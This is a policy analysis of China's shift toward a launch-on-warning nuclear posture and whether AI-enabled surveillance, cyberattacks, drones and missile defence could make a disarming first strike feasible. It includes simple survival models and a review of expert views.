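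China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Crews would have had to fit the warheads before firing, so China could hardly have launched on warning even if its leaders had believed a warning. This protected China against false alarms better than any rule about sensors could, but China had to trust that enough weapons would survive an attack. According to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study for the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, traditional Chinese thinking held that a country able to retaliate after an attack did not need early warning.

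Chinese missile exercises have followed the same plan. Cheng cites research by Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, showing that units practise launching after an enemy nuclear strike, in conditions that include radioactive contamination.

### What outsiders have seen and what they infer

Chinese military writers call launching on warning "early warning counterstrike". The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the armed forces' Academy of Military Science, said that once China had confirmed that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles at it, it could "rapidly launch a nuclear missile counterattack" before the enemy's missiles exploded.

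The newest official American account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published on 23 December 2025. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) quotes its new technical details. Chinese infrared satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can "probably" corroborate the alert, which would probably let China's leaders order a launch before the first explosion. Much of this rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

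| Evidence | What outsiders have observed | What rests on inference or secret intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | About 320 new silos near Yumen, Hami and Ordos, visible in commercial satellite images | More than 100 contain missiles, and some will stand ready for prompt launch |
| Satellites | Three satellites that China describes as serving telecommunications | They carry infrared sensors that watch for missile launches |
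| Radars | Large phased-array radars at sites from Xinjiang in the west to Shandong in the east | They can track an attack and inform leaders in time |
| Launches | A test into the Pacific in September 2024 | Several missiles fired in quick succession that December, as practice for a counterstrike |
| Warheads | A long-standing practice of separate storage | A small number now sit on missiles in peacetime |

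Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial imagery of the silo fields to confirm that more than 100 silos are loaded. Korda allows that the Pentagon may know this from informants or intercepted communications. But a loaded silo is not necessarily ready to fire, because its missile may have no warhead. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and that about 34 of them may have been on missiles in January 2026, some perhaps at sea, though with considerable uncertainty about the second figure. If the Pentagon's count and this estimate are both roughly right, most of the missiles in the new silos have no warheads, and China could not launch them on warning without fitting warheads first. It might do so in a crisis, but fitting hundreds of warheads would be hard to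 hide and could look to Washington like preparation for an attack.

The launches can also be interpreted in more than one way. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon thinks the December salvo showed that China can fire several silo-based missiles rapidly, as an early warning counterstrike would require. Crews would need the same skill to retaliate between waves of an attack or to strike first, so launch speed alone does not show which of these China plans to do, just as it did not for the Soviet missiles that could leave within three minutes. The Pacific test was China's first into that ocean since 1980. Decker Eveleth, an American analyst whom Cheng cites, suggests that it may have simulated an early warning counterstrike, but a government might want to test a missile at long range for many other reasons.

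Chinese texts do not settle the matter either. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* dropped the 2013 edition's passage on early warning counterstrike but called for missiles to be kept on relatively high alert, able to launch soon after an order. Cheng takes this to mean that China wants to be able to launch quickly without binding itself to launch before the enemy's warheads explode. But the National Defense University produced the 2020 edition and a different institution produced the 2013 one, so the change may simply reflect different authors. A government white paper of November 2025, quoted in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building but does not specify how China would respond to a warning.

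*Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders 2025) finds that China has all three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: warning systems, forces on alert, and a command structure that can process a warning and send orders quickly. It also finds that the armed forces do not appear to have adopted the posture. This assessment is probably right. Cheng goes a little further and thinks China is likely adopting the posture, but expects only some of the silos to go on alert and cannot tell how many.

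### A model in which two or three silo missiles survive

Silos are a strange choice for a country worried about a first strike, because anyone with commercial satellite images can find them. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, simulates an American attack with submarine-launched warheads on China's silos in 2025 and on a larger force imagined for 2035, using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. It estimates that in 2025 China should expect no silos to survive. In 2035, no more than two or three missiles would be left, even if every silo in the new fields held a missile with its warhead already fitted.

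The model takes the accuracy of the American warheads and the hardness of the silos from earlier studies. Its standard case for 2035 assumes that half of the missiles carry warheads in peacetime, though the estimate of two or three survivors holds even if all of them carry warheads. It also assumes that China does not launch before the American warheads arrive.

The number of Chinese silo missiles that would survive an American strike depends heavily on how well the American weapons work. If the United States aims two warheads at each of 320 silos, and each warhead has slightly more than a 90 per cent chance of arriving and destroying its target, only two or three missiles survive. If the chance is 80 per cent, about 13 survive, and if it is 70 per cent, about 29. China would lose more than nine-tenths of its silo missiles in each case, although 29 missiles could destroy many cities. Nobody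 has ever tried an attack on this scale, and the doubts that sceptics raised in 1981 about a Soviet strike on American silos apply here too.

CSIS therefore concludes that the silos add little to China's second-strike capability unless China adopts a mature launch-under-attack posture (here, launching before impact), supported by a more robust warning system than three satellites can provide. Even a one-in-four chance of launching 320 missiles in time would raise the expected number of surviving missiles from about three to more than 80.

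The silos have some value even without launching on warning, because destroying them would take many American warheads. Targeting each silo with two warheads would use 640 of the about 1,800 that the United States has deployed. CSIS points out that Washington would have to hold perhaps half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, so an attack on China would use up too many of the rest. American cruise missiles might be accurate enough to destroy silos without nuclear warheads, but the fields are too far inland for them to reach. The model estimates how few missiles might survive an attack, but it does not cover whether an American president would ever order one.

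### Why China is doing this

Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, writes that policymakers and scholars outside China do not know why it is expanding its arsenal so fast. Cheng suspects that some Chinese officials do not know either. But the reason Chinese writers give most clearly is fear that American weapons could destroy China's missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop those that survived. Zhang finds that this worry was the main cause of the buildup, and that Beijing decided the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, after coming to see the United States as its main adversary. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, named the same two dangers in 2013 when explaining why some colleagues opposed the no-first-use pledge. Each danger makes the other worse, because a missile defence too weak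 to stop a full attack might still stop a few dozen surviving missiles.

Chinese military researchers also say they fear AI-aided surveillance. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, in which researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". A quicker American decision would give China less strategic warning, but the time between launch and impact would stay the same.

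This fear is very unlikely to have started the buildup, because Beijing had settled its scale by 2016 and was building the silos by 2020, but it may help explain why China is continuing. China's mobile missiles depend on hiding to survive a first strike, while missiles in silos can escape one by launching on warning. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University suggested that a country could counter the destabilising effects of AI by making its silos better able to withstand a first strike. CSIS estimates that hardening alone would not be enough, which leaves the option of launching before the incoming warheads arrive.

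Chinese sources do not state coercive aims. The November 2025 white paper insists that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". But a government planning to intimidate its neighbours would be unlikely to announce it, so the official denials prove little. Some American officials and analysts infer that Beijing wants parity with the United States, or a force that would deter Washington from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Chinese sources offer more support for a desire for status. Xi wants a "world-class" military, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites China's declared ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks that widening gaps in perception shape the rivalry more than deliberate design on either side.

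The warning network is better evidence of China's motives than the number of warheads. A government afraid of losing its missiles would need sensors that let it fire them within minutes, while one that mainly wanted prestige would have less need for them, because it could get most of that prestige from missiles that foreigners can count. Fear of a disarming strike therefore probably explains the move towards launching on warning, even if other motives influenced the size of the force. This fear is compatible with coercive aims, because a state prepared to run risks over Taiwan would also want to be sure that nobody could disarm it.

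### Whether it breaks the no-first-use pledge

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". Chinese officials and military writers disagree about whether launching on warning would break this promise. The 2013 textbook says it would not, because the enemy would already have launched. Articles from the Rocket Force University of Engineering, which belongs to the service that operates China's land-based missiles, likewise define an early warning counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike. But in 2019 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called on all nuclear states to give up launching on warning, which he said would violate the pledge.

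The textbook's argument is sound if the warning is true, since a country that has fired nuclear missiles has used them in any ordinary sense. If the warning is false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever its leaders believed. The textbook tries to prevent this by requiring certainty that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles. But satellites and radars can show only where a missile is going, not what it carries, so China could also break its no-first-use pledge by mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one. China can therefore launch on warning and keep its pledge only if its sensors, and the people interpreting them, make no mistake.

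Some Chinese military writing had already qualified the no-first-use pledge. A 2004 text on missile operations considered threatening to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked nuclear plants or major cities with conventional weapons, or endangered the regime, although it also reaffirmed the pledge. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired major general, says those who want to abandon the pledge are a minority.

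The new silos may weaken foreign confidence in China's no-first-use pledge more than any textbook does. While China kept nearly all its warheads in storage, other governments had some physical evidence that it was not planning to strike first. Cheng finds two possible signs of a move away from the pledge, warheads fitted to missiles and higher alert, but no exercises that practise first use and no official retreat from the pledge. Cheng's conclusion that China still holds to the pledge and wants to retaliate faster seems reasonable, though an American planner looking at loaded silos could not tell whether they were meant for faster retaliation or a first strike.

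### A new warning system and an untested chain of command

With only three warning satellites, China has little margin if one fails. It has radars that can check the satellites' reports, but officers may not be required to wait for radar confirmation. Korda thinks the Pentagon's description suggests a system like the American and Russian ones, which rely on dual phenomenology, or confirmation from two independent types of sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably has no firm rule of this kind. They cite Chinese research on merging data from several sensors into one verdict, which can make it hard to tell whether a radar independently detected anything. They also cite a strong emphasis on speed. For example, the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that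 slowed command and control. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot know the real procedure with confidence.

Chinese specialists are well aware of the danger. Engineers with military ties have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and in 2021 an expert in the official *PLA Daily* used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom find that the specific remedies Chinese authors propose are mostly technical, and that these authors rarely discuss political rules that might slow a launch.

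China would also have very little time. According to the Pentagon, an alert takes up to four minutes to reach a command centre, and on Blair's schedule the American system needs about ten minutes between the president's order and the last launch. If China were equally quick, its leaders would have about one minute to decide how to respond to a submarine-launched missile that arrived in 15 minutes, or about six minutes if it arrived in 20. They would have to spend some of that time waiting for the radars. Hans Kristensen, quoted by Cheng, expected a Chinese posture to allow only "a couple of minutes of deliberation".

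Cunningham writes that members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, and the Central Military Commission must agree to put nuclear weapons on alert or launch them. Xi sits on the committee and chairs the commission, so in an emergency his agreement might be enough, but officers would still have to reach him. He could save time by giving commanders launch authority in advance. Cheng thinks Xi would be reluctant to do so, given how tightly he holds power and how many missile commanders he has purged.

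American and Soviet officers learned to distrust their warning equipment partly by experiencing its failures. The Soviet satellite false alarm came less than a year after the Oko system formally entered service. Nobody outside China knows what false alarms its warning network has produced or how officers dealt with them. In 2024, China also dissolved the organisation that ran its large radars, and corruption investigations have removed dozens of senior officers across the armed forces. The Pentagon attributes malfunctioning lids on some silos, which could prevent the missiles inside from launching, to corrupt procurement.

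Russia could help with some of this. In 2019, Vladimir Putin named early warning as an area of cooperation with China (Baev 2026). China has shown less interest in a missile launch notification agreement with the United States, which might prevent alarms like Russia's in 1995.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

China is also improving forces that could survive an attack without being launched promptly, but these have serious weaknesses. CSIS reports that China keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines on patrol at all times. These submarines are far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters near China, from which even the new JL-3 missile cannot reach most of the United States. On 6 July 2026 China tested a submarine missile over more than 7,200 kilometres. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was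 the older JL-2, fired to its full range for the first time. That range is enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks the JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on China's submarines, so it is not obvious why China would test the older missile.

The mobile missiles would fare better if they left their bases in time. In peacetime they sit in fixed garrisons, where CSIS expects very few to survive. CSIS models them dispersing to underground sites in a crisis, but estimates that even then, if American surveillance keeps improving, an attack in the 2030s would leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. At 425 kilotons each, those warheads would still be a terrible threat to American cities, but they are few enough that supporters of missile defence hope to stop them.

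China's nuclear forces would fail in different circumstances. Mobile missiles need strategic warning to disperse, while missiles in silos need tactical warning to launch. Submarines need neither if they can stay hidden, but China's probably cannot yet do so. A surprise attack that caught the mobile missiles in their garrisons might still give the silo crews a few minutes' notice, and launchers already dispersed might survive if the warning system failed. Having both mobile and silo-based missiles reduces the pressure to act on a doubtful alarm, but only if China's leaders believe that enough of the mobile force would survive.

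China will need years to build quiet submarines, but it already has the silos and most of the sensors. Cost probably matters too, since survivable basing was several times as expensive as warning equipment in the 1981 American comparison. Chinese leaders may therefore see launching on warning as a way to protect the silo missiles until the rest of the force improves. Harold Brown's Pentagon also called its version an interim measure, but the United States has kept the option for more than 45 years.

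## Whether launching on warning would defeat an AI-enabled disarming strike

Launching on warning can save missiles that an enemy knows how to find, if the warning comes in time and somebody acts on it. It should therefore work well against an attacker who has used AI only to find targets and hit them more accurately, but it would work badly against one who has also used AI to shorten the warning, corrupt it, or keep the launch order from reaching the missiles. People who think AI could make a disarming strike possible expect an attacker to try several of these things at once.

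### How many missiles a state could expect to fire

A simple model separates the two effects. The number of missiles a state can expect to retaliate with is

R = qN + (1 − q)sN

where N is the number of missiles it has, s is the share that would survive if it rode out the attack, and q is the chance that it launches in time. If the launch succeeds, all N missiles get away. If it fails, the state has only sN left.

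Suppose a state has 400 missiles in silos and an attacker aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, a missile has a 4 per cent chance of surviving both, so on average 16 survive the attack. If the state also has a 30 per cent chance of launching all its missiles before the warheads arrive, the expected number that escape destruction rises to about 131. The table shows what happens if AI improves the attack.

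| Attack | s | q | Expected missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% kill chance per warhead, state rides out the attack | 4% | 0 | 16 |
| 80% kill chance, state may launch in time | 4% | 30% | 131 |
| 90% kill chance, state may launch in time | 1% | 30% | 123 |
| 90% kill chance, attacker also disrupts warning and command | 1% | 5% | 24 |
| 90% kill chance, state rides out the attack | 1% | 0 | 4 |

Better accuracy reduces the state's expected 131 missiles by only about 8, because most of the 131 comes from the chance that the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive. Disrupting the launch lowers the total by another 99. Once warheads are fairly accurate, an attacker gains much more by reducing q than by reducing s.

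The average of 131 missiles is a little misleading, because the attacker would face either 400 missiles, with a 30 per cent chance, or about 16, with a 70 per cent chance. Sixteen would be enough to deter a government that could not bear to lose a few cities. The chance of a prompt launch, q, matters more to a government that hopes to intercept 16 missiles or is prepared to let some through. Even with the more accurate warheads, such an attacker would have to reduce q to about 1.5 per cent to bring the expected number down to ten, and it could not measure q nearly that precisely. The defender could not measure q either, and might believe it was still 30 per cent after an attacker had secretly cut it to 3 per cent.

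In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, AI policy researcher Pimpale presents the most detailed case that AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Pimpale breaks a prompt launch into six steps, from detecting the attack to getting the missiles a safe distance from their silos. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of working in time, the whole sequence would succeed about 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, that falls to about 26 per cent. An attacker can therefore greatly reduce the chance of a prompt launch without fully disabling any part of the system. This arithmetic treats the steps as independent, but the death of a president or well-placed malware could stop several at once.

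How much warning a state gets depends on how the attack arrives.

| Route to disarmament | Likely warning | Time before impact | What a prompt launch could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles against silos | Satellites, then radars | About 30 minutes | Most silo missiles |
| Submarine missiles fired from near the coast | Satellites, perhaps radars | 5–10 minutes | Little, unless part of the attack arrives later |
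| Missiles against mobile launchers | Satellites, then radars | 10–30 minutes | Launchers whose crews are ready to fire |
| Torpedoes or underwater drones against submarines | Probably none | None | Nothing at sea |
| Attacks on sensors, communications or leaders | Faults and silence, which may have innocent causes | Uncertain | Only missiles that an order can still reach |
| Drones or sabotage at missile bases | Local reports and explosions | Seconds to minutes | Missiles at bases not yet hit |
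| Defences against retaliation | Depends on the strike that comes first | Depends on the strike | Nothing directly, but a large salvo is harder to stop |

### Better missiles against silos

Silos were vulnerable to land-based missiles well before modern AI. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. AI could improve guidance further, but greater accuracy would not help an attacker destroy missiles that had already left their silos.

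Greater accuracy may affect leaders' willingness to strike more than it affects s. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press suggesting that average targeting errors could shrink to a few metres. Attackers could then use much smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands of civilians rather than millions. Leaders who would never consider killing millions might then consider a strike. The defender would need its deterrent more, even if s had barely changed.

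An attacker who knows that the defender launches on warning has good reason to choose faster weapons. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired on low, flat paths from submarines near the coast could hit coastal targets in under five minutes and inland targets up to 3,000 kilometres away in about ten. (His later article gives ten minutes for 2,000 kilometres.) In Blair's timeline for the United States, the president is only finishing the first briefing at minute 10. Even a leader who decided within five minutes might find that the attack had already destroyed some of the command posts needed to carry out the order.

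The attacker's main difficulty is getting enough submarines into position. In 2006, Lieber and Press described a hypothetical American strike on Russia that needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. Submarines, bombers and cruise missiles would hit first, and land-based missiles would follow a few minutes later. They expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to respond, by which time most of Russia's force would be destroyed. The United States normally had only eight or nine missile submarines at sea, so in their scenario some stayed at sea past their scheduled return while replacements left on schedule. Pimpale thinks the basic plan would still work but doubts that the United States could prepare most of its bombers without Russia noticing. Each extra submarine near the coast also makes discovery more likely. If the defender noticed the preparations, it would have strategic warning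 and could disperse its mobile launchers and send more submarines to sea.

Pimpale calls this the approach that depends least on AI. A state that cannot respond within ten minutes is therefore vulnerable whether or not its rival leads in AI, and adopting launch on warning will not change that.

He also considers weapons that would give even less notice. An attacker might hide warheads in orbit, perhaps inside a satellite it described as a data centre, and drop them with a few minutes' warning or none. This would violate the Outer Space Treaty, so the attacker would have to launch and maintain a large nuclear force in secret until it was ready to strike. It might instead disguise a single rocket carrying many warheads as an ordinary satellite launch. Both ideas are much more speculative than submarine missiles, which already exist.

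### Finding mobile launchers and submarines

AI could contribute more to the search for hidden weapons, because much of that work is sorting through data. The fullest sceptical account is an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. Winter-Levy accepts that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI trained on pictures of mobile launchers could shrink the area an attacker has to search, perhaps by orders of magnitude. In most public models of such an attack, the attacker then covers that smaller area with nuclear warheads.

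Those warheads would arrive on missiles, so the defender would get the usual warning. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, half of which would survive an attack, and a 30 per cent chance of firing them all before the warheads land. It can expect to retaliate with 65 missiles. If AI cuts the surviving share to 5 per cent, the expected number falls to about 34, compared with five if the state rode out the attack. Prompt launch helps a lot here, but it gives up the ability to wait, which is why states buy mobile missiles. Mobile crews also probably have worse communications than silo crews.

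In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues that AI combined with cyber tools, hacked phones, drones and sensors in space already gives attackers a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. His example is a car insurance app that learns a customer's habits from the phone's location and movement. The app shows how much AI can infer from rich data, but drivers install it themselves to get a discount. Missile crews try to produce as little data as possible, and some of what they do produce may be meant to deceive.

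Winter-Levy and Lalwani list several cheap ways to hide launchers. Crews can move them at night or under cloud, stretch netting over roads, build decoys, and drive faster. In a crisis, the defender might also attack the satellites tracking the launchers. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale agrees that a state could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, although he expects AI-assisted surveillance to find most launchers anyway.

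A prompt launch would protect submarines much less. An enemy submarine or underwater drone that had followed one from port could torpedo it, and the warning satellites would have no rocket to detect. Submarines on patrol rarely transmit, so their government might not notice the loss for some time. An attacker who knew a submarine's position could also use a nuclear warhead as a depth charge. Pimpale calculates that a one-megaton explosion would destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles. The satellites would detect the missile carrying the warhead, but the submarine would still have to receive an order and fire before the warhead arrived.

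Getting that order through might be difficult. The United States sends messages to submerged submarines by very-low-frequency radio, from large shore stations that an attacker could easily hit. Aircraft provide a backup, but they no longer stay in the air all the time. They transmit at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts from the ground, and Pimpale suggests that an enemy could jam them. A missed message matters less while submarines can stay hidden and wait for another. If an attacker could find them, they might be destroyed before the order arrived.

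The most disputed technical question in this debate is whether AI will make submarines findable. Pimpale thinks no single sensor would be decisive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, especially near the surface. Satellite lasers can reach about 200 metres down but not through cloud, and magnetic sensors work only at a range of a few kilometres. He thinks AI could combine these methods well enough to reveal nearly all submarines within two to four years, if it also sped up the building of satellites and drones. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, so the old ones might be unable to hide for a period before it arrived.

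Winter-Levy emphasises that the ocean is vast and noisy, and that a defender could easily broadcast recordings of submarines to mislead searchers. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. An attacker also has very little room for error, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Submarines have been temporarily exposed before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became very good at following Soviet submarines, and one Pacific Fleet commander later said that his staff could "do a body count". The Soviet Union responded slowly, with quieter submarines, longer-range missiles and patrols in protected waters. Throughout that period it also had land-based missiles, and a prompt launch would be most useful in that situation. If AI exposed a state's submarines for a few years, the chance of launching its silo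 missiles before they were destroyed could partly compensate.

### Attacks on sensors, communications and leaders

Pimpale thinks AI research helps an attacker most directly with cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, because that work is almost entirely software and intelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy collects arguments for and against the idea that advanced AI would let one state dominate the others. One argument against is that states can keep their command and control systems thoroughly disconnected from outside networks. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, spread to computers with no internet connection.

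The evidence from 2026 supports some concern. In June, Pimpale cited Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a demonstration that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. He still thought it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, and expected such flaws to be more useful for confusing operators, delaying them or making them doubt their equipment. That could easily be enough to defeat launch on warning, because Blair's schedule has almost no slack at the end. A delay of five minutes could leave many American missiles on the ground.

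However, a model that finds flaws in software it can examine may not help against a secret network that the attacker has never seen. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker would need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time and could not test its malware on the real target. A simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the system. The defender would have the actual software and could use AI to find and repair its flaws, though it would have to replace old military code without introducing new faults. For now, a cyberattack seems more likely to gain time for other weapons than to stop a launch altogether.

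Launching on warning depends most on communications with silos, which are among the hardest to cut. Silos do not move, so a state can connect them with buried cables, and Pimpale concludes an attacker might be unable to sever a network with enough redundant lines. Mobile launchers and submarines depend on radio and a small number of satellites. An attacker could therefore isolate much of the force meant to ride out an attack and still fail to isolate the silos.

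The attacker could instead kill the people who give the launch order. Pimpale estimates that authority would take five to 15 minutes to pass to someone else and that decapitation would add a delay of about ten minutes overall, although elsewhere he suggests that the transfer could take more than 30. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, likewise predicts that decapitation would delay retaliation by minutes or hours rather than prevent it. Ten minutes is longer than an American president would have to make the decision, so a successful decapitation would probably prevent a prompt launch unless the president had given instructions in advance.

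A strike on the leadership would also leave nobody to surrender. Pimpale thinks leaders who had lost most of their weapons but few of their cities might negotiate, so an attacker hoping for that outcome would have to leave them alive and able to communicate. The same leaders could use those minutes to order a launch. Some states have also arranged to retaliate after losing their leaders, Britain through the letters its prime ministers leave for submarine commanders and Russia through its Perimeter system. In the model, these arrangements do not raise q, but they make a state more likely to use the weapons that survive.

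An attacker might also leave the equipment working and try to make the defender distrust it. Pimpale suggests attacking during a solar storm, when the defender might blame radio and radar faults on the storm, or staging an accident that damages a warning satellite. If the missiles came from submarines, leaders might not know whether the United States, Russia or China had fired them. He expects such tricks to delay a launch by only a few minutes. They would work best against careful officers, who would want to check the warning before believing it.

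### Drones and sabotage

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 showed that an attacker can smuggle drones deep into a nuclear-armed state. Delaney considers a more ambitious attack, in which AI-guided miniature drones set off small explosions that temporarily block a rival's missile launch mechanisms. He thinks the drones would probably miss some of these mechanisms, so the victim could still fire perhaps dozens of warheads. If drones blocked 95 per cent of 400 silos, for example, 20 missiles could still launch.

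Satellites built to detect the exhaust of large rockets would not detect the drones. The first warning would be a report from a guard or an explosion at a silo. In principle, crews at bases that had not yet been hit could launch immediately. But their leaders would be ordering a nuclear strike in response to small conventional explosions, with no missile track to show who was responsible. Guards, jammers and stronger silo doors would be a much better defence, with no risk of starting a war by mistake.

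Drones would be more dangerous as the opening of a larger attack. If they jammed the silo doors shut and ballistic missiles followed, the missiles inside the silos could not launch even if the warning system worked perfectly, so the attack would reduce q.

Cruise missiles raise a similar problem. The main example in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is India's use of BrahMos missiles with AI-based guidance against Pakistan in May 2025. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026)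 cites the same war in warning that AI-targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation, though Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. No government could assess a warning, choose a response and launch in 45 seconds, so launching on warning cannot counter some of the threats that neighbours this close pose to each other.

### Defences that stop the retaliation

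An attacker does not need to destroy every weapon if it can intercept those that survive. Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the plan because some submarines, launchers or silo missiles would probably escape. The United States has 44 interceptors meant for intercontinental missiles, and he gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If the 16 survivors in the earlier example carried one warhead each and no decoys, those interceptors would stop all but about two. If all 400 missiles had launched on warning, the same interceptors would stop about 24, and 376 would get through.

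Pimpale thinks AI could make defences cheap enough for a superpower to deploy thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. But at any moment, most orbiting interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 of them, and many times that for a modern missile whose engines burn for less time. At 1,600 per missile, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles fired together from one region. The interceptors would stop all 16 missiles that survived a disarming strike, but only a fraction of the 400 that a prompt launch could send up.

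Better missile defence therefore makes launching on warning more valuable, as American supporters of the policy argued about Soviet defences around 1980. The launch still has to succeed, and an attacker who had planned the strike would have its defences ready.

A state would have some notice that a rival was building a shield on this scale. The same essay cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years for Golden Dome, the missile defence the United States is now pursuing, and calls it generous. Winter-Levy says an American defence could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He also points out that a state could get round even a perfect shield with weapons such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, which it would not have to launch within minutes of a warning.

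### Whether anyone could carry out the whole strike

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike could become feasible two to five years after one country gains a large enough lead in AI, and that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it. He sets his scenario in the mid-2030s. AI models already do much of the programming his scenario assumes, so building, testing and deploying the hardware would take longer. He estimates that satellites would take at least a year or two.

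His argument relies more on falling costs than on new physics. A defence that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the competition, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. As evidence that such savings are possible, he cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this is intellectual work that AI might do.

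These figures do not support Pimpale's tenfold saving. Even if AI did all the research, administration and sales for nothing, the companies' total spending would fall by only about 50 to 70 per cent. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale argues that it could, because a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 although its components cost a few thousand. Such savings may be possible for specialised electronics, but they are less obviously possible for propellant, welding or test flights.

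Winter-Levy and Lalwani give a different reason to doubt that the strike would work. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and silos, destroy them nearly simultaneously, disrupt command and stop any weapons it missed, without ever rehearsing against the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system enough to attack if it reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. If five parts of the operation each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of all five working would be 59 per cent. The defender's six steps must also all work, but the attacker, unlike the defender, can choose not to begin.

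Scholars and policymakers also disagree about how much of an arsenal a strike must destroy to succeed. Winter-Levy describes a dominant academic view that destroying 90 per cent is not very useful, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long favoured limiting damage, on the theory that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Launching on warning is worth more to a state whose rival sees value in limiting damage.

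*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* falls between these positions. It considers a strike on the weapons alone unlikely to succeed, but finds success plausible if the strike is combined with missile defences. It concludes that even a large American lead would probably not be enough against China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia would be more exposed because it has almost no ability to compete in AI, and smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

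The sceptics have the better case for now, at least where the target is one of the three largest nuclear powers. No one has shown that AI can find all of a major power's hidden weapons, and Pimpale himself considers months of secret coordination between military services the biggest uncertainty. But Winter-Levy allows for what he calls windows of vulnerability, when AI improves faster than other states can adapt. Other states might not notice some of these windows. New satellites and interceptors are hard to hide, but a country that got better at analysing the intelligence it already collected might show no outward sign of it.

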